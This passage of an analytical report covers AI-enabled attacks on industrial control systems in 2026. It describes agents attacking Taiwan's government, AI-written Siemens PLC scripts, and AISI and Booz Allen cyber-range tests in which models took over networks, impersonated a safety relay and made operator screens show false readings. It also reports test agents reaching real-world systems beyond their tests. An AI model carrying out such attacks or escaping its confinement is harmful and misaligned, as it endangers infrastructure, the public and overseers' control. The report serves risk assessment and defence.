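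The theft from Taiwan's government is better established. The attackers compromised at least 85 user accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They launched 12 waves of attacks over about four days, with up to eight agents working at once, according to SecurityBrief Asia. When one technique failed, the agents looked up alternatives online and tried again. They found ordinary weaknesses, such as passwords based on employee numbers. The agents also searched for unknown flaws, but TechRadar noted that Dream could not confirm any that worked against the live systems.

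Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that attackers had used AI agents against government websites, but it may have been describing a different attack from the one Dream reported. The ministry said the attack began on 20 July, according to HSToday's *Taiwan Government Says It Was Hit by ‘Abnormal’ AI-Assisted Cyberattack*, while Exploring ChatGPT placed the campaign Dream reported in early July. Dream concluded from the language in the files that the operator used Chinese, but did not name a state or group.

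Whoever built the system used public AI models and open-source agent software. If they downloaded the models, no developer could have noticed the misuse and closed an account, as Anthropic did in 2025.

Attackers kept using agents in the autumn. The security company TrendAI analysed three autonomous or AI-assisted campaigns, and The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers one of them. Forlini's *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (2026) describes hackers as turning into "AI agent babysitters".

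### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency warned that attackers were using AI to target industrial controllers directly. Their joint advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, covers five families of Siemens controllers, including the safety controllers that run a plant's protective shutdowns.

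The agencies did not name the attackers, who use internet scanning services to find poorly protected controllers that are online. They use AI to turn public information about the devices into scripts, which they revise quickly and disguise as legitimate monitoring software. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory and program. The attackers have entered devices that had default or minimal password protection. Their main targets are in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial buildings.

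This is further than the Monterrey intruder got. Attackers can skip the first two stages if a controller is exposed to the internet. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably at the third stage, studying equipment and testing techniques so that they could disrupt it later. They reported no physical effect. They were less clear about whether the attackers had begun to alter anything, because they list writing data to controllers as a current activity but elsewhere describe it as a future step.

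It is harder to say how much difference AI made. The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce such tools. Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security-testing company Frenos, similarly told Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, that the barrier used to be expertise and is now time. He added that once attackers have finished this kind of reconnaissance, the rest of the operation takes little effort. That is doubtful at a plant with working safety systems and staff who can take manual control.

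The scripts also depend on publicly known flaws and an existing free software library that lets programmers communicate with Siemens controllers. A competent programmer could probably have written them without AI, so AI would have helped a novice far more. Because the agencies didn't identify the attackers, outsiders cannot tell whether they were novices or competent programmers. The agencies also didn't say how they knew that AI had written the scripts, or how many controllers the attackers had entered.

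The advisory nonetheless describes almost exactly what the NCSC had forecast in June about attacks on ageing technology. What remains unproven is the scale.

### The water utilities

The attackers who caused physical effects that summer used a simpler method. From 27 July, water companies in at least seven states reported that someone had remotely accessed their controllers and changed the passwords and network addresses, so staff could no longer monitor or control the equipment. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), issued three days later, lists loss of pressure and flooding among the results. At least one organisation also found that the programs on its controllers at several sites differed from the originals.

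Sources told ABC News that the intrusions had spread to at least a dozen states by 4 August (*At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say*, 2026). CISA later counted more than 100 exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July, according to SecureWorld (*Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*, 2026). Most often the controller was connected directly to a cellular modem. Some utilities had also bought similar network set-ups from outside contractors, which may have let attackers repeat a successful intrusion at several of them.

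The FBI recorded flooding and pressure loss. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that, according to US officials, some utilities told residents to boil their water and switched to manual operation. But CISA found no significant disruption, and police in Michigan knew of no effect on public health, so the flooding and pressure loss were presumably local and brief.

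The FBI and EPA did not mention AI in their alert, but some later coverage linked AI to the water attacks. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, wrote that the device the AI-generated scripts targeted had "played a key role" in those attacks. Siemens makes that device, but when the FBI issued the alert, it had seen the water attacks only on controllers made by Rockwell Automation.

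The same people could be behind both campaigns. According to Greig, federal agencies said in July that hackers affiliated with Iran were targeting controllers from several companies, including Siemens and Rockwell. Iran is also the prime suspect in the water attacks, but officials had not confirmed its involvement when ABC News reported on them. Even if the same people carried out both campaigns, that would not show that AI helped cause any flooding.

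In both campaigns, the attackers looked for badly protected controllers that were reachable from the internet. The water attacks are evidence that an attacker can cause small physical effects at many sites without AI if the owners have left the equipment exposed. Experts who spoke to Sabin thought AI had changed how quickly hackers can learn to handle specialised equipment, but not how they get in. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks said attackers might once have had to obtain a device or work through its manuals first.

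### The British power plant

At around the same time, a cyberattack shut down a British power plant for four days. The Telegraph first reported the attack on 22 August and attributed it to suspected Iranian hackers. Michael Shanks, the energy minister, confirmed a cyber incident at a "small-scale energy generator" without naming it, according to *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026). The shutdown had no noticeable effect on the national power supply. Shanks said the government had briefed the heads of energy companies afterwards.

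Nothing published connects the attack with AI. It is also unclear how far the attackers got. They may have stopped the plant through its controls, or the owner may have shut it down as a precaution, as Colonial Pipeline did in 2021. James Griffiths, a former adviser to the intelligence agency GCHQ, told Zorz that four days could count as a fairly quick recovery, depending on the scale of the attack. He was more concerned about whether the attackers could have moved from the plant to other parts of the grid. Mueller told Sabin that he had "medium confidence" that the same attackers were responsible for the British and American incidents, but acknowledged that key details, including the type of plant, were still unknown.

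### The American response

Federal agencies responded to the summer's attacks mainly with advice. The FBI, which is leading the investigation, and the EPA told utilities to take controllers off the internet, set strong passwords, use the switch that blocks changes to a controller's program, and practise running the plant by hand. The August advisory on Siemens devices also recommended patching, monitoring and making an inventory of equipment. CISA directed water utilities that needed help to an EPA technical assistance programme.

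Utilities are free to ignore this advice. During the Biden administration, the EPA tried to require basic cybersecurity at water utilities, but it withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it. Federal cuts to cybersecurity resources and uncertainty over grants have also left communities more vulnerable, Mayuresh Dani of the security company Qualys told Sabin.

The attacks strengthened the case for compulsory standards. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reported growing support for stricter oversight and for more money for utilities. Greig reported that several proposals followed the intrusions, including water cybersecurity legislation in the Senate. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo doubted that defenders could keep up while they depended on "bureaucratic budget cycles and multiyear legislative processes".

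The agencies did not ask AI developers to do anything. They did not name the model that wrote the Siemens scripts, so no company could tell from the advisory whether its product was involved. The open letter that OpenAI and Anthropic joined in August was also mostly a call for others to act.

The espionage case of 2025 shows more clearly what a developer can do itself. Anthropic closed the attackers' accounts, notified authorities and affected organisations, improved the software that detects malicious requests, and began work on detecting autonomous attacks early. It published its account of these measures in November 2025, and two months later the intruder in Monterrey was using Claude to look for a way into the waterworks.

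## Will AI bring a sudden disaster or a steady rise in attacks?

Many security specialists expect AI to bring a steady rise in attacks, and the cases published up to late 2026 fit that view. Controlled tests fit it less well, because models released up to February 2026 could barely start a simulated attack on industrial controls, but by May one model could finish it. A steady rise could also lead to a sudden disaster, because with enough attempts, one may succeed even if each has only a tiny chance.

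### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. "Cooling Tower" involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. "The Last Ones" involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. "Zero Energy", the newest and hardest, simulates a well-defended corporate network, not a power station.

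| Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Corporate, 32 steps | 1.7 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Corporate, 32 steps | 9.8 steps on average |
| Newest models up to February 2026 | Industrial, 7 steps | 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested by May 2026) | Industrial, 7 steps | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested by May 2026) | Corporate, 32 steps | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
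| GPT-5.5 (tested by May 2026) | Corporate, 32 steps | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| Kimi K3, open-weight (July 2026) | Corporate, 32 steps | Finished 1 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra (reported December 2026) | Zero Energy | Finished all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (tested November 2026) | Zero Energy | Finished all 12 runs |

The first three rows come from *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper that compares seven models. The two corporate range averages are based on runs of 10 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. With 100 million tokens, models did up to 59% better, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker could therefore get further by spending more money, without learning anything new.

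AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Because the sample is small, 3 successes in 10 attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had failed the industrial range in April, but it got stuck in the part that simulates office IT, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking OT.

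AISI also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether their results were the start of a faster trend, partly because the longest task in its test suite takes an expert only 12 hours.

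The two older ranges leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. They have no defenders trying to stop the intruder and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Their designers planted a route for the model to find. The model also starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in first.

Some of these objections don't apply to Zero Energy, which has no planted route and took AISI five months to build with the security company SpecterOps. The models had to take control of the part of the network that holds the fictional company's research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance since April. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. The fastest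 successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

The models succeeded partly by doing original research. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. In late 2025, the security company Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reported that AI attackers wrote good individual commands, but that their main weakness was losing track of long plans and recovering badly from dead ends. Irregular warned against relying on these weaknesses, and a year later the weaknesses did not stop the models on Zero Energy.

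Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the test was still easier for the models than attacking a real company would be. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Automated software protected the machines, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. One important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. However, the models could have done better with human guidance or a larger budget.

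### Tests on industrial equipment

*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos, an industrial security-testing company, tested ten models on planning attacks against systems such as the software that monitors water treatment. The models received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps to a given goal. In 2,520 attempts at complete attack plans, three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. The best foreign open-weight model scored 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%.

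Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check the scores or tell whether the weaker models lacked skill or refused to help. The company also sells security testing to the industries it says are at risk. Above all, the study tests planning, and a plan that looks sound can fail when a device behaves unexpectedly.

Booz Allen, an American consultancy and defence contractor, tested attacks on real equipment. Its laboratory in Virginia imitates a factory, with hundreds of devices, working controllers and a robotic arm. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* that frontier models achieved all eight goals. In one run, a model was acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes after breaking through the outer defences. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it. The models had to wait for human approval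 before any physical action, and Booz Allen, like Frenos, sells security services. Even so, its test is the most direct evidence that current models can get from an office network to working machinery.

### How long until anyone can download the same ability

Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it beyond its developer's control. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so defenders have some time to prepare before new capabilities become available in this form.

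That delay is getting shorter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far.

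AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of 32 on average on the corporate range, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But it finished the range once, three months after AISI reported that a closed model had done so for the first time. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

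OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one will match it between about March and June 2027. That is an extrapolation, and AISI warned that it could not tell from its July estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

### Familiar methods, used faster

Recent attacks support the case for a steady rise. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new. Their agents combined security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Organisations that had neglected basic precautions had less room for error, but the precautions still worked.

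A week later, the NCSC sounded more alarmed in its response to the Zero Energy results, a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Both statements can be true, because the first is about typical attackers using cheap tools and the second is about the best models with their safeguards off. Cheap tools are only months behind the best models, so this autumn's attacks are weak evidence of what attacks will be like in late 2027.

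### Knowledge of the plant, and its safety systems

Sceptics also argue that an intruder needs knowledge of the particular plant to cause a physical effect, and can't get that knowledge from general training. Dragos found that AI gave the Monterrey intruder no new ability specific to industrial systems, which supports their argument.

Booz Allen's test is the best reply. Its staff gave the models only the network's boundaries, with no engineering documents or guidance on OT. One model found that a protective relay, which cuts the power when it detects an electrical fault, was sending the same unanswered request every second. The model identified the relay as important for safety and worked out how to impersonate the device the relay was trying to reach. Another model edited the wrong version of a control screen, detected that nothing had changed, then found the right version and rebuilt its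 attack.

These models learned the plant by exploring it, which weakens the argument about knowledge but does not refute it. Booz Allen's devices use standard industrial protocols, and a model may do worse on rare equipment. Exploring is also risky for an intruder who wants to stay hidden, because industrial devices can fail when they receive unexpected traffic. A failure could alert the operator or cause unintended damage.

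Safety systems and manual control are a separate obstacle. In Booz Allen's laboratory, one controller at first rejected a command to stop, and a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often found another way. One found a gateway with open connections to fourteen industrial devices, through which it could command the controllers while making "the operator screens lie". Staff who see false readings may not know that they need to take manual control.

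But the test did not measure whether a model could cause a serious accident, and moving a robotic arm is very different from destroying a turbine. Some protections are purely mechanical, such as a valve that opens when pressure gets too high, so software cannot reprogram them. This is the sceptics' best argument, because no published test or attack shows AI defeating a plant's full set of protections.

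### Speed, intensity and control

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer offers a more general reason to doubt forecasts of disaster. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), written before capable AI agents existed, he argued that hackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, in which improving one usually worsens another. Hackers work by secretly misusing systems someone else built. If they hurry, they have less time to study the target, so the effect is weaker or they get caught. If they want a more intense effect, they need more time and run a greater risk that something goes wrong.

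Russia's attacks on Ukraine were his main evidence. The 2016 attack on Kyiv's grid was meant to cause lasting damage but caused only a brief blackout. The 2017 NotPetya malware had a far greater effect, but it spread beyond its makers' control, from Ukraine to companies around the world.

AI might loosen this trade-off by helping attackers study a target faster. They could then move quickly and still achieve a strong effect. Booz Allen found that one run combined work that used to take several specialists and days of effort.

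Control over AI agents is harder to improve. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. If leading AI companies cannot always confine an agent to a test, a criminal group probably can't confine one to its chosen target.

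This gives a state planning a precise strike reason to be cautious, but an attacker who doesn't care about collateral damage can give up control to gain speed and intensity. Maschmeyer's argument is therefore stronger against forecasts of deliberate, well-aimed destruction than against the possibility of another NotPetya.

### Who has reasons to hold back

The most capable attackers work for states, which have reasons for restraint. A blackout that kills people could bring retaliation, and using hidden access usually means losing it. The NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' basic goals, which supports this view.

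But a state that holds back in peacetime may not do so in a war, which is why Horne worries about states gaining hidden access in advance. Criminals and extremists have less to lose from retaliation, and until now a lack of skill has held them back more than caution. As open-weight models improve, these groups will need less skill, so fear of retaliation will prevent a smaller share of the attacks that are technically possible.

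### Whether defenders can keep up

Defenders use AI too. The NCSC expects them to keep their structural advantage because, as Martin reports, they own or run the systems under attack. They can install sensors, change the systems and decide what counts as normal behaviour, while an intruder has to work in an unfamiliar system.

In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of CSET looked across the whole of cybersecurity and found no single answer to which side AI favours. He concluded that AI will help both attackers and defenders in many ways, and that defenders can take steps to tilt the balance towards themselves.

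Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gave the sharpest reply in September 2026. He argued that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". An attacking agent gets a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or fails, and automated tools do well with such signals. A defending agent often has no way to know whether it has succeeded. It also acts on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to approve each action and take responsibility for it.

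Chismon was writing about organisations in general, but his argument applies more strongly to a power station or waterworks, where a failed change can stop the plant. The NCSC's two positions are compatible if defenders have the long-term advantage but need years to use it. Chismon said that defenders could not yet rely on AI agents. On this reading of the NCSC's positions, the danger is greatest in the next few years, especially for operators with old equipment and few staff.

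### How small chances add up

Suppose, for illustration, that each serious attempt on infrastructure has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in *n* independent attempts is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 5% for 50 attempts and about 63% for 1,000. In this example, AI could make a disaster more likely than not by making attempts cheap enough that attackers make twenty times as many, even if they become no more skilled. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 1,000 such runs would cost $168,000.

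The calculation also shows that the absence of a disaster so far offers little reassurance. Attackers targeted more than 100 American water systems in July 2026 without causing a disaster. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of causing one, 100 independent attempts would still pass without a disaster about 90% of the time.

Real attempts are not independent, and this can greatly change the result. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a widely used safety system has a fatal flaw. If it does, each attempt has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and if it doesn't, no attempt can succeed. The average chance per attempt is still 0.1%, but the chance of any disaster is now about 1%, whether attackers make 50 attempts or 1,000. If the flaw exists, though, 1,000 attempts would cause about 100 disasters. Utilities that buy the same controllers and hire the same contractors share weaknesses in this way.

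Attempts also affect the odds of later ones. If defenders learn enough to halve each attempt's chance of causing a disaster after every 100 attempts, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 attempts falls from 63% to about 18%. If attackers learn faster and double each attempt's chance halfway through, the overall chance rises from 63% to about 78%.

A very large disaster may need many successes at once, as GovAI found for the power grid. If an attack has to disable ten sites together and has an independent 50% chance at each, it succeeds about once in 1,000 tries. Raising the chance at each site to 60% makes the attack about six times as likely to succeed.
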